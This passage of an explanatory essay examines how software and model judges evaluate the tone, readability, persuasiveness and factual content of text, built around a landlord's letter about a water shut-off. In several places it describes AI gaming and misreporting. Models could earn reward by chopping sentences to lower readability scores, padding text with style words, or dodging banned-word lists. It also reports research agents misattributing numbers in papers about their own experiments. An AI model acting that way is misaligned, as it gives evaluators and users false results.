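*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared VADER and TextBlob with human readers. Ten people rated the sentiment of each of 501 sentences from 1 to 7, and their ratings agreed closely. On a typical sentence, VADER was off by 1.18 points and TextBlob by 1.46, while model judges were off by 0.37. The programs' mean scores were much closer to the readers' mean, with VADER off by 0.05 points and TextBlob by 0.02, compared with 0.07 for the judges.

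The averages look good because ratings that are too high cancel ratings that are too low. A program that gave every sentence the same middling score could do just as well on average but would be useless for checking one letter. Some of the word lists' error may come from converting their scores from a scale of −1 to 1 to the readers' scale. I would be surprised if that explained such a large gap, since the judges' error was less than a third of VADER's.

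Toxicity, roughly how rude or hateful a text is, was harder to rate. The human raters agreed less with each other, and the judges' typical error rose to 0.61 points. Two *trained classifiers*, smaller models that learn one category from labelled examples, were off by 0.97 and 1.31 points, mostly because they rated sentences as less toxic than readers did.

### What counts as formal?

Formality looks like a better candidate for rules because many of its signs are visible in the text. Yu and colleagues sort sentences into three levels. Slang, emojis, interjections and misspellings mark a sentence as informal, while contractions and direct address ("you", "hey") mark it as casual. Formal sentences contain hedges ("it appears that"), passive verbs, and nouns in place of verbs, as when "we will cut off the water" becomes "an interruption of supply will occur".

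A program can easily find contractions and emojis, but would have more trouble finding the other signs. If it applied the list literally, it would have to classify any letter containing "you" as informal, even an eviction notice. Yu and colleagues gave their rules to human annotators and to OpenAI's GPT-4o, both of which can presumably make sensible exceptions.

They then used their definition to re-examine GYAFC, a standard collection of informal sentences that people had rewritten to be formal. A trained classifier labeled 91.1% of the roughly 100,000 rewritten sentences formal. GPT-4o applied the stricter definition to a sample of 1,000 and labeled 9.8% formal.

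Their explanation is that the people who wrote GYAFC's sentences only had to make each one more formal than the original, and often did so by correcting the spelling and removing slang. That is convincing, but the 9.8% also depends on having a "casual" level for the remaining sentences. A reader who had to choose between formal and informal might well call "Blue is my favorite color" formal. The two figures mainly show how much a formality score depends on how formality is defined.

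The classifier may also be at fault. In a separate test on sentences whose formality was clear to human raters, one multilingual classifier labelled everything formal, so it got every informal sentence wrong and its accuracy was 17.5%. Yu and colleagues cite the same source for this classifier as for the one that accepted 91.1% of GYAFC. A classifier that accepts nearly everything can score well on a collection in which every sentence is supposed to pass.

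### Classifiers and model judges

Classifiers do better than that in other tests, though not by enough to settle individual cases. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) tested automatic checks on sentences that models had rewritten from positive to negative or the reverse. It measured how well each check's scores correlated with human ratings of the change, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. For English, a trained classifier reached 0.51 and GPT-4 reached 0.92. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, reached 0.16 when it gave a rating and 0.49 when it had to answer yes or no. In Hindi and Bengali, its ratings correlated slightly negatively with people's.

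*A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2025) also points out that a classifier needs separate training examples for each style, and that the usual classifier does not measure how strongly a text has the style. It also describes a known way to cheat in tests of rewriting, which is to copy the original sentence and add some words typical of the new style. In the landlord example, this would mean leaving the notice cold and adding "sorry, regret, apologies" at the bottom.

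Checks on imitation can be tricked in a similar way. Common ones compare a text with the author's writing by counting shared words and phrases, measuring its distance from a list of characteristic words, or running a classifier. *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025) notes that such measures can correlate weakly with human judgment, and that random sentences taken from the target style can inflate a score. A program could therefore score well on the landlord's style by pasting together sentences from his old letters, even if the result never mentioned the water.

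For these reasons many developers leave style to a model judge. *Step-by-Step Mastery* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) has GPT-4o compare two responses and keep the one that follows the instruction better. Judges agree with people much more on some questions than on others. In *ConvoDrift* (2026), a judge's agreement with the human majority on whether the tone of a conversation had changed, and in which direction, was 0.89 and 0.93, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Pauli and colleagues had Llama 3 70B rate how strongly a text showed a style, the correlation between its ratings and people's ranged from 0.25 to 0.63. Detecting a change in tone is probably easier than rating the strength of a style.

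### Recovering a tone that the text never names

Another approach is to test whether a reader can recognise the tone. *ExpressivityBench* (Tint, Sagar and colleagues, 2026) does this with a guessing game. A model must write a certain kind of text, such as a poem, that conveys one item, such as "joy", from a list, without naming that item or conveying any of the others. If the text names the item, the model writes a new text. Another model, the *grader*, then sees only the text and the list, and must pick one item.

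The score is the *mutual information* between the intended item s and the guess ŝ:

I(s; ŝ) = Σ p(s, ŝ) log₂ [p(s | ŝ) / p(s)]

This measures, in bits, how much the guess reduces uncertainty about what the writer intended. Dividing it by the uncertainty before the guess gives a number between 0, when the guess is no help, and 1, when it always identifies the item. If half the texts are formal and half informal, a grader that is right 80% of the time on each scores only a little over 0.25.

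The same formula applies to the invented letters. Knowing whether a letter contains "sorry" provides about 0.07 of the 0.97 bits needed to know whether readers find it apologetic, a score of 7%. If every letter contains the word, the score is zero.

Tint and colleagues first tried 11 tasks on students at Arizona State University, using texts written by people. The students gave 814 answers, 74 per task. They could almost never identify a writer's hobby or profession, so the researchers dropped those two tasks and kept nine. In the table, the fourth column gives the students' score. The last column gives the range of seven models' scores relative to the score for human writing, with GPT-4o grading both. A 1 means that the model's writing conveyed as much as the human texts did.

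| What the text conveys | Kind of text | Options | Students' score | Models relative to human texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | Line of dialogue | Cautionary, witty, apathetic, apologetic | 0.97 | 0.84–1.06 |
| Writing skill | Argumentative essay | High, low | 0.72 | 0.00–0.64 |
| Genre | Story excerpt | Science fiction, thriller, romance, humour, fantasy | 0.34 | 1.83–3.22 |
| Author's age | Blog post | Under 20, 20 to 30, over 30 | 0.30 | 0.57–1.06 |
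| Formality | Text message | Formal, casual | 0.26 | 0.00–1.05 |
| Emotion | Poem | Sadness, love, peace, joy, courage, surprise, hate | 0.24 | 2.18–3.32 |
| Film-style age rating | Story excerpt | G, PG, PG-13 | 0.19 | 0.88–3.67 |
| Author's gender | Blog post | Male, female | 0.19 | 0.08–1.34 |
| Political slant | News headline | Left, centre, right | 0.15 | 0.14–0.92 |

The students agreed strongly with each other (0.85, on the same kind of scale as in *ConvoDrift*), yet on most tasks they recovered less than a third of the information in the labels. The agreement figure pools all the tasks, so agreement may have been lower on some of them. But if the students agreed about formality, they shared a standard that doesn't match the dataset's labels.

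To choose a grader, Tint and colleagues compared five models' answers with the students' most common answers. GPT-4o matched them 92% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B did worst at 72%. They picked the model that answered most like people over the one that was right most often, because an unusually perceptive grader would give credit for signals that human readers miss.

None of the models, which all date from 2025 or earlier, did well on everything. They were very good at emotion and genre but poor at writing skill and political slant. Mistral 7B scored zero on skill, which means the grader could not tell its deliberately bad essays from its good ones.

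The scores above 1 need careful interpretation, because the models were told to convey one of seven emotions and avoid the other six, while the human poets weren't writing with that list in mind. We would expect the models' poems to be easier to classify. On tone, by contrast, the human lines already scored 0.94, so the highest score a model could get was about 1.06, which GPT-4o reached.

GPT-4o also scored highest on five of the nine tasks, with itself as the grader. It may be more skilled at these tasks, or it may easily identify its own way of signalling joy. The comparison with the students can't show which explanation is right, because the students read only human-written texts.

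### Recognisable but wrong

The guessing game captures something that a word search misses, because the grader can use the whole text. A model that conveys an apology without any particular word gets credit if the grader notices. But the rule against naming the item bans only the word "apologetic", so "sorry" is still allowed. When the alternatives are cautionary, witty and apathetic, a single "sorry" may give the answer away, so the model that learned to write it every time could do well here too.

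The landlord also faces a harder choice than the grader does. He needs to tell an apology from a brush-off, but "brush-off" isn't on the grader's list. Because the grader must pick a label from that list, it may call a grudging letter apologetic simply because "witty" fits even less well. The landlord also wants the letter to be both calm and apologetic, while in the test the model is instructed to convey one tone and suppress the rest.

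Tint and colleagues worry most about texts that overdo it, which they call "hyper-expressivity". Asked for joy, GPT-4o wrote "My heart bursts with radiant sunshine and glittering laughter spilling through every pore." A grader is unlikely to mistake that for sadness, and the score has no penalty for excess. The researchers suggest that a higher score may be undesirable beyond some point, but they did not ask people how natural the models' texts seemed. If a landlord's letter apologised in every sentence, graders would probably guess its tone correctly every time, but some tenants would think the landlord was mocking them.

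## Can a program tell how a text will affect its readers?

The landlord's letter should be clear to people who read little English and persuade them to store water. Whether it meets these conditions depends on the tenants as well as the text. Programmers can estimate clarity with a proxy that is decades older than language models. Persuasion has no equally established proxy, so researchers usually measure it by experiment.

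### The Flesch-Kincaid grade

A *readability formula* estimates how hard a text is to read from features that a program can count. One of the most common is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which researchers developed for the US Navy's technical documents. *Refining patient education on autologous chondrocyte implantation*, a study of patient information about a knee operation, uses the standard form:

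grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The result corresponds to a US school grade, so a text that scores 6 should suit readers aged about 11 or 12. According to *Readability Reconsidered* (2025), a few US states have used readability formulas to set legal requirements for documents such as insurance policies.

Either of these invented sentences could appear in the landlord's letter:

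- A: "Please fill some bottles with water tonight, because there will be no water in your home tomorrow."
- B: "Draw your fill tonight, as the mains are off from dawn."

| Sentence | Words | Syllables | Calculation | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17 | 24 | 0.39 × 17 + 11.8 × 24/17 − 15.59 | 7.7 |
| B | 11 | 12 | 0.39 × 11 + 11.8 × 12/11 − 15.59 | 1.6 |

Sentence B scores six grades easier, but it is much harder for a tenant who has learned only everyday English. The tenant probably knows every word in A. In B, "draw" looks like something people do with a pencil, and "mains" may mean nothing to them. Both words have one syllable, and the formula measures words only by their syllables.

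The order of the words makes no difference either. Sentence A written backwards, from "tomorrow" to "please", still scores 7.7. Adding full stops lowers the score considerably, so "Please fill some bottles. With water. Tonight. Because there will be no water. In your home. Tomorrow." scores 2.2. If a developer rewarded a model for low grades, the model might learn to write letters like that.

Even a correct grade needs interpretation, because formulas differ in how much understanding they assume. According to *Multiple Automated Health Literacy Assessments of Written Health Information*, a reader at a text's Flesch-Kincaid grade is expected to score 35% on a cloze test, in which readers fill in words missing from a text. SMOG, a formula based on the number of long words, assumes a score of 100% on a multiple-choice test, and the older Flesch Reading Ease score assumes 75%. The percentages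 aren't directly comparable because the tests differ, but "eighth-grade level" doesn't mean the same thing in each case. The difference matters because a tenant could understand most of the letter and still miss the date.

### Formulas against real readers

*Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues, 2025) explains that the people who devised these formulas gave readers comprehension tests and chose the weights that best predicted the scores. Rudolf Flesch, who devised the Reading Ease score, wrote in 1948 that data on how easily adults read a passage would be far better than the grades of children answering test questions, but nobody had collected such data.

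Gruteke Klein and colleagues tested whether readability formulas measure ease of reading. They used 30 newspaper articles, each in its original form and in a version simplified by language teachers. They tracked the eye movements of 638 adults reading the articles, including 278 whose first language was not English. Each person saw a given paragraph in only one version, chosen at random, and about 106 people read each version. The researchers then calculated how much simplifying each passage changed its readability score and its readers' eye movements. If a formula measures ease of reading, simplification should have eased reading most in the passages whose scores improved most.

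The simplification cut the time spent on each word by 12 milliseconds for native speakers and 32 for non-native speakers. But the formulas were poor at predicting which passages would benefit most. Two commercial systems that schools use did especially badly, and six language models, including GPT-5, were also weak when they had to assign each text a grade level. Word length and word frequency usually did as well or better on their own. The best predictor overall was *surprisal*, which measures how improbable each word is given the words before it. The results were similar for native and non-native readers.

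This test is demanding because a formula must rank small changes to texts on the same subject. A formula can fail it and still tell a picture book from a mortgage contract. *ELI-Why* (2025), a study of explanations that models wrote for people with different levels of education, found that explanations for more educated readers had longer sentences and scored as harder to read. Reading speed also doesn't show understanding, because a tenant could read sentence B very quickly and learn nothing from it.

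*Interpreting Classical Readability Formulae as Surprisal* (2026) proposes treating a readability score as a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a particular population, and fitting the score to what those people know, for example with data on their vocabulary. The word "mains" would then count as easy for British plumbers and hard for recent immigrants. Someone would have to collect this information about the readers and supply it to the checker.

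The most direct evidence on clarity comes from asking readers questions about the text. Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, did this with 4,563 people and 31 difficult texts on subjects such as medicine, law and finance. They randomly assigned participants to read the original, a version that Google's Gemini had simplified, or both. Each text came with two five-option multiple-choice questions. Readers of the originals answered 44.3% of the questions correctly, and readers of the simplified versions answered 48.2% correctly. Biomedical articles showed a much larger gain of 14.6 percentage points.

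So simplification by a model can improve understanding, though not by much on most subjects. Guidroz and colleagues, who work at Google, developed their system using another Gemini model to rate readability instead of relying on Flesch-Kincaid, because they had found that changes in the Flesch-Kincaid score had only a limited correlation with people's ratings of how easy a text was to understand. They also excluded anyone who neither spoke English natively nor used it as a main language, so the landlord can't learn much from their result about the tenants he is worried about.

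Many other studies ask readers whether they understood, which is easier than testing them. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) combined 38 studies of models rewriting the reports that doctors produce after a scan. The rewritten reports scored five or six grades easier on Flesch-Kincaid. Patients and other lay readers rated their understanding of them at 4.04 out of 5, compared with 2.16 for the originals. That is a very large improvement in how well readers felt they understood. But about 7.2% of the rewritten reports contained errors, and a patient who clearly understood a wrong sentence would also give it a high rating.

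Guidroz and colleagues measured both readers' confidence and their scores, and the two did not always change together. Participants became significantly more confident about biology and about literature and philosophy, but the researchers do not list either among the subjects where scores improved. *Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations* reports two randomised experiments on simplified health information. Simplification raised perceived understanding, and the paper calls for objective tests of knowledge as the next step.

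Some trials don't measure readers at all. *Online Plain Language Tool and Health Information Quality* is a randomised trial, usually the strongest kind of evidence, but its main outcome is the SMOG grade of the text. It can show that a writing tool changes the text, but not whether readers understand it better.

### Do models write at the level they are asked for?

Models often miss the reading level they are asked for, usually by writing text that is too hard. *RephQA* (2025) asked models to answer public-health questions at a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 6 and without medical jargon, and most struggled to reach the target. *Classroom AI* (2026), a study of explanations for school pupils, found no single prompt that consistently produced the intended grade level, and the models tended to write at too high a level for younger children.

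*Large Language Models for Generating Patient Education Materials* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 30 studies in which models wrote new leaflets for patients. Only three of the results reached the sixth-grade reading level that the US National Institutes of Health recommends for such material. Most of the studies tested models from 2023 to early 2025, so current models may well do better.

A simple remedy is to put the formula in a loop with the model. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026) describes a system with five levels of difficulty. The system scores each generated text with four readability formulas, including Flesch-Kincaid, and counts a hit if the average falls within the band for the requested level. This is a good way to get a text with the right score, but it doesn't test the text on readers. Both the "mains"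 sentence and the chopped-up one could count as hits at an easy level.

Optimizing for the score can also damage the content. In *RephQA*, models that did simplify their answers sometimes left out qualifiers, the words and clauses that limit a claim. *Medical Text Simplification* (2023) found that choosing words for their Flesch-Kincaid score alone could introduce invented statements, so it balances readability against a second score for consistency with the source. In the landlord's letter, shortening "You may need to boil the water" to "Boil the water" would make the sentence easier to read but change its meaning.

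Omissions are harder to attribute to simplification. In *Ability of Large Language Models to Answer Patients' Questions*, experts on eye disease reviewed leaflets that models had written at a seventh-grade level. They complained much less about jargon than they did when no level was specified. Their most common complaint was that the leaflets left out long-term monitoring. But they did not rate the leaflets significantly less complete than the ordinary versions, so the models may have left monitoring out of both.

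Sometimes a text needs hard words. *Quality and Readability of Four AI Chatbots Answering Search-Derived Patient Questions* points out that answers about a hormonal disorder have to include terms such as "hyperaldosteronism" and "hypokalemia", which raise the score. The landlord would have the same problem if his building were on Wellington Avenue, because the six syllables in the name would raise his score even though every tenant knows the street.

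It is also difficult to tell from a single text which level was requested. *Alignment Drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for Interactive Spanish Tutoring* (2025) had models act as Spanish tutors for beginner, intermediate and advanced learners. The tutors' language was harder on average for the higher levels, which shows that the instruction had some effect. But the scores overlapped, so a given reply could have come from more than one level.

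Li and colleagues found that most of the leaflets were understandable, but many did badly on *actionability*, which is whether readers can tell what they are supposed to do. Readability scores can't reveal this gap either. A tenant might understand that the water will be off but not realise that she should fill some bottles. Li and colleagues also note that patients rarely take part in these evaluations.

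The landlord could learn a lot by asking a few tenants who read little English to read a draft and tell him when the water will be off. If they give the right dates and had no other way to know them, the letter is clear enough about the dates for those tenants. Persuasion is harder to check, even for someone who can talk to the readers.

### Why persuasion needs a control group

Suppose a tenant reads the letter and fills three bottles that evening. The letter may have persuaded her, or she may have already planned to fill them because she saw the water company's notice. Y₁ is what she does if she gets the letter, and Y₀ is what she does if she doesn't. The letter's effect on her is Y₁ − Y₀, but only one of these ever happens, and her behaviour that evening gives no information about the other.

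Asking for her opinion before and after doesn't solve this. She might change her mind because a neighbour spoke to her, or because the first question made her think, or because she wants to please the person asking. In a randomised experiment, researchers assign some people to receive the message and others to a control group, and compare the averages:

estimated effect = average outcome with the message − average outcome without it

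Random assignment makes the two groups alike except for chance differences, so the control group shows roughly what the first group would have done without the message. The result is an average, from which we can infer little about any one reader. An average shift of 3 points could mean that everyone moved by 3, that one person in ten moved by 30 and the rest didn't move, or that half moved up by 10 and the other half moved down by 4.

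Small effects take many people to detect. For two groups of equal size, the number needed in each is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² / (difference)²

The 1.96 comes from a 5% significance level, which is the risk researchers accept of seeing an effect where there is none. The 0.84 comes from 80% *power*, which is the chance of detecting the effect if it exists. Suppose people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, their answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, and a message shifts them by 3 points. Then n is 2 × 7.84 × 625 / 9, or about 1,090 people per group.

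Measuring attitudes beforehand can reduce this number. If people's earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the earlier answers cuts the number needed to about 390 per group. Detecting a 1-point difference between the effects of two letters takes nine times as many people as detecting a 3-point difference, or about 9,800 per group without the adjustment.

The landlord would count the households that store water instead of measuring attitudes. If the letter raised their share from 50% to 60%, a big success, he would need about 385 households in each group to detect the increase reliably. He would also have to stop his tenants from talking to each other, because those who got the letter could pass its advice on to the control group.

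If he only wants people to have water, and doesn't care whether the letter was responsible, he can knock on doors and count bottles, with no control group. He would then know whether the tenants are prepared, but not whether the model followed his instruction to persuade them.

### What the large experiments measured

Researchers have run persuasion experiments of the necessary size, mostly on politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest, which involved 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation in which a model tried to persuade them. The researchers compared their final answers with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

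A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points further than a 200-word message by the same model, a 41% larger effect, which puts the message alone at about 7 points. GPT-4.5's results were similar. The message is the closer match for the landlord's letter, though giving a political opinion on a survey is very different from filling a bathtub with water. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

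The models used one of eight strategies, including telling stories, appealing to people's moral values and supplying facts. Instructing a model to focus on facts and evidence worked best, with an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

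Those claims were often less accurate. A checking system that the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers rated 81% of claims overall as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 78% under other instructions and 62% under the instruction to focus on facts, which also made the model more convincing.

The falsehoods were probably not what persuaded people. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, and it made more false claims without becoming significantly more persuasive. They suggest that inaccuracy may be a by-product of making so many claims. A model trained on even a perfect measure of how far readers moved would still be rewarded for a persuasive letter with the wrong dates in it.

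Models can also out-persuade people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations in which models competed with ordinary people, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to prepare and could win up to £1,000. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points relative to a control group that chatted about a non-political topic, and the models shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

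When the researchers limited a model to messages of about 50 words and made it reply as slowly as a person, it lost its advantage over debaters who had since received coaching. In the result most relevant to the landlord, which concerns behaviour, models raised more than three times as much real money for the charity Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared models with real campaign advertisements in two experiments with 19,145 people in total. On whether illegal immigrants should qualify for cheaper tuition at state colleges, a conversation with a model raised support by 20.3 percentage points, and a campaign video raised it by 13.5. A conversation takes more time and effort than watching a 30- to 60-second video, so the comparison may not be entirely fair.

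Models did less well in earlier studies. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled studies comparing persuasive messages by models and by people, and found an average difference of 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. Newer models and longer conversations probably explain much of the change, and the limit on message length in the debaters' experiment also suggests this.

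### Can a model predict the result?

Testing a letter on thousands of people is slow, so a program that could predict the result would be useful. One approach is to simulate the readers. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments with representative samples of Americans, which measured 476 effects on 105,165 participants. They prompted GPT-4 to answer as the participants would under each condition, then calculated the differences between conditions as they would with real people. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured ones and were at least as accurate as human forecasters' predictions.

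This is strong evidence that a model can anticipate average effects. But a high correlation over hundreds of treatments can come mostly from separating those that do a lot from those that do almost nothing, and it doesn't require accuracy about the size of an effect. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) cites a review of over 100 simulation studies, which concluded that simulations often get the direction right but are much less reliable about size. The landlord's question is also narrower, because he wants to know which of two similar letters would work better on the same tenants.

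Jung and An's own work comes closer to that question by testing whether models can pick the headline that drew more clicks. The website Upworthy used to show readers different headlines for the same article, assigned at random, and record how many people clicked. Jung and An used 2,892 pairs of these headlines in which one had clearly done better. Guessing would be right half the time. An open model with 8 billion parameters was right in 53.7% of cases, and Claude Opus 5.5, a far more capable model from Anthropic, was right in 72.1%.

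They then trained the small model on clicks from earlier Upworthy tests, and its accuracy rose to 86.5%. Even a simple statistical classifier trained on the same kind of data did slightly better than Opus. Before this training, the small model tended to favour headlines phrased as questions, which got fewer clicks. This preference seems to reflect a common but mistaken belief about what attracts readers.

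These figures slightly overstate the models' accuracy, because Jung and An left out the tests without a clear winner, about a third of the total. When the trained model had to choose the best from a full set of headlines, typically about four, it was right 46% of the time. The text may also lack the information needed to predict how people will respond. No method that used only text did much better than chance at predicting how long people watched short videos. Clicks also show only that a headline attracted attention, not that it changed anyone's mind.

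Having a model simulate several readers doesn't necessarily improve its predictions. *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (2026) compared a panel of ten simulated readers with a single "generic reader" on Upworthy headlines, and Jung and An report that the panel ranked the headlines less accurately.

Models do much worse at predicting whether a text will persuade a particular person. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested this with ChangeMyView, an online forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and publicly mark any reply that changes their mind. The study paired 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful ones to the same posts. Eight models, including GPT-5.5, judged each reply while playing the person who wrote the post. They were wrong in 41% to 46% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.5 did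 best, scoring 0.178 on the scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Some models were too easy to persuade and others too hard, but they agreed with each other much more than with people, so a panel of model judges would repeat many of the same mistakes. People were more likely to change their minds when a reply used words and ideas that weren't in the original post, whereas the models favoured replies that stayed close to it. The models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility.

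Another person might also struggle to guess what will change a stranger's mind, so the models' limitations don't fully explain this low score. *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection* (2025) gives more reason for optimism about the same forum. It used a language model to rate features of each argument, such as how interesting it was, and trained a separate statistical model to predict success from the ratings. As with the headlines, this method learns partly from what real people did.

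The best test of a predictor comes from the political experiments of 2025, because the researchers used it to choose messages and then measured the effect on new people. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's belief. At every turn, a model wrote at least 12 replies and the predictor picked one. This increased persuasion by 2.3 points with open-source models, but by less than a point on average with the leading commercial models, perhaps because their candidate replies were more alike. The share of accurate claims by the open-source models fell by 2.2 percentage points.

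### Persuasive writing and persuaded readers

A judge needs different evidence to check "write in a persuasive style" than to check "persuade these readers". Persuasive style, like tone, can be judged from the text alone. A model judge can read the landlord's letter and decide whether it gives a reason to store water, answers the likely excuse that two days isn't long, and ends with a clear request. Readers may disagree about borderline cases, but they can judge the style without waiting to see whether the recipients store water.

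Whether the second instruction was followed depends on what the tenants do. A judge that has only the letter can forecast their response, which helps in choosing between drafts. But a benchmark that counts a favorable forecast as a pass replaces the instruction with a proxy, and that proxy can be wrong even when the letter has all the marks of good persuasion.

After the debaters lost to the models, Hackenburg and colleagues let them practise against the winning model and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The debaters then made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, the feature that seemed to make the models persuasive. A judge looking for evidence-rich argument would have seen a great improvement, but the debaters' effect on people rose by only 1 point, which could easily be chance.

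The advice to use facts doesn't work equally well for every model either. In the comparison with campaign advertisements, Chen and colleagues gave four models the instruction that had worked best in the UK, which was to persuade with information. It made little difference to Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, and it reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. All the conversations might have satisfied a request for an informative, persuasive style, but only an experiment could show that GPT-4.1 was more persuasive without the instruction.

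A water company that sends thousands of letters asking customers to store water before a shut-off could randomise the wording, record which households stored water, and train a predictor on the results. The predictor would be reasonably trustworthy for similar letters to similar customers, until a model learned to raise the predictor's score rather than persuade customers. A landlord with 20 flats has too few tenants to do this. He can ask a judge whether the letter makes a good case, and he can check on the evening before the shut-off which tenants have stored water.

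## Can a program check what a text says and whether it is true?

A persuasive letter with the wrong dates would lead the tenants to fill their bottles on the wrong evening. Suppose the water company's notice contains these facts. The company is replacing a water main. It will shut off the water on Mill Lane on 12 March and on Station Road on 13 March, from 8 am to 6 pm each day. Residents should boil their drinking water until the next morning.

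The landlord could give many instructions about content, from including a particular word to leaving out nothing important. For each, the table shows what a checker would need and what errors a simple check would make. The simple check searches for the instruction's own words or, where the notice matters, compares the text with the notice.

| Instruction | What a checker needs | False pass | False fail |
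|---|---|---|---|
| Use the word "boil" | The letter | "The boiler will be off" | "Boil your drinking water", if the search ignores words with capitals |
| Cover how to flush the toilet | A way to recognise the topic in any wording | "Questions about your toilet? Ring me." | "Pour a bucket of water into the bowl." |
| State that the lift will keep working | A way to tell an assertion from a denial, a question or a guess | "I cannot promise that the lift will keep working." | "You can still take the lift." |
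| State only what follows from the notice | The notice, and a way to work out what follows from it | Mill Lane on 13 March and Station Road on 12 March | "The water will be off for ten hours", because "ten" is not in the notice |
| Give the true dates | Knowledge of what the company will do | The letter copies a misprint from the notice | The letter gives a corrected date that is not in the notice |
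| Leave out nothing important | A list of what matters to these tenants | Every sentence is correct, but the advice to boil water is missing | The letter omits Station Road, where none of the tenants live |

Code can check only the instruction to use a word. A programmer can fix both of the check's errors by matching whole words and ignoring capitals. Readers would mostly agree about the toilet and the lift, but no short program can read well enough to check those instructions. Checking the others also requires information from outside the letter.

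Whether a text follows a document is separate from whether it is true. The annotators for *VetScore* (2026), a fact-checking method for veterinary advice, marked a claim as supported if the cited excerpts supported it, even when they suspected that the source was wrong. They marked a true claim as unsupported if the excerpts did not support it.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

AI agents often make mistakes like the swapped streets when they write papers about their own experiments. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 such papers and looked for their sources in the agents' files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the files but came from a different experiment, measurement or run. A program that checked only whether a number appeared somewhere in the files accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers.

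The researchers also wrote a stricter program without a language model. It tests whether the words around a number in the paper identify the right entry in the files, and compares that match with the matches for similar numbers nearby. Human annotators agreed with the program on 78 of the 85 claims it accepted (92%). But it accepted only 23% of all claims, and the annotators could trace most of the others to a proper source. A language model given the same evidence found more of the traceable claims, but it accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

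So a program can check this kind of claim fairly safely if its users will tolerate many false fails. The same was true of the halting checker that accepts only programs with fixed loops. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend sending the claims that the program can't confirm to a person, rather than treating them as errors. That could save a lot of work on a long research paper, but the landlord has only two dates and two streets to check and would do better to read the letter.

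### Banned words and banned topics

Suppose the landlord is about to raise the rent and doesn't want to announce it in this letter. He could write, "Do not use the word 'rent'." A program can check this easily, as long as it searches for the whole word so that it doesn't reject "current".

He wants the letter not to mention the rent increase, but a search for "rent" misses "From April you will pay £40 more each month." If he also searched for "pay" and "more", the program would reject "You may need more bottles than you think." A longer list of words catches more paraphrases but also rejects more acceptable sentences. If a developer used the list in training, the model could learn to earn the reward by announcing rent increases in words that aren't on the list.

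Hints are even harder to check. "I will write again soon about another change to your tenancy" might reveal the news to tenants who have heard a rumour and mean nothing to the rest. A reader would have to know what the tenants already know to judge that sentence. Even then, two careful readers might disagree about whether a hint counts as a mention.

A word list can also reject a reply that follows the instruction. Suppose the landlord uses a model to answer tenants' messages and tells it not to discuss the rent increase. A tenant asks about it, and the model replies, "I can't discuss the rent increase here. Please ring the office." This reply obeys the instruction but contains the forbidden words. A word list would reject the reply under this instruction and also under an instruction not to *mention* the increase, which the reply does break.

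Bans also take more work to check than positive instructions. A checker needs to find only one clear sentence about flushing the toilet to show that the letter covers it, but it has to check every sentence to show that the letter never touches on the rent.

In RECAST, Guo and colleagues use code to check whether a response includes or excludes keywords, and a model judge to check its topic. One topic constraint requires the response to focus exclusively on how intense training affects children psychologically, which bans every other subject, and nobody could write a word list that covers them all. A model judge can at least detect a paraphrase, though it would need information about the planned increase to detect a hint of it.

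### Five claims from one letter

To check a whole text, researchers use *factuality checkers*, which combine language models with a source of evidence, usually a search engine. Most of these systems split the text into claims, search for evidence and decide whether the evidence supports each claim (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *EAVer*). They then combine the verdicts into a score.

Here is an invented passage from the landlord's letter:

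> The company is replacing a water main. Mill Lane will have no water on 13 March, and Station Road will have none on 12 March. The water will be off for ten hours. Cloudy tap water is usually harmless.

The passage contains five claims. The last column shows the verdicts of a crude checker that searches the notice for each claim's main words.

| Claim | Does it follow from the notice? | Careless checker |
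|---|---|---|
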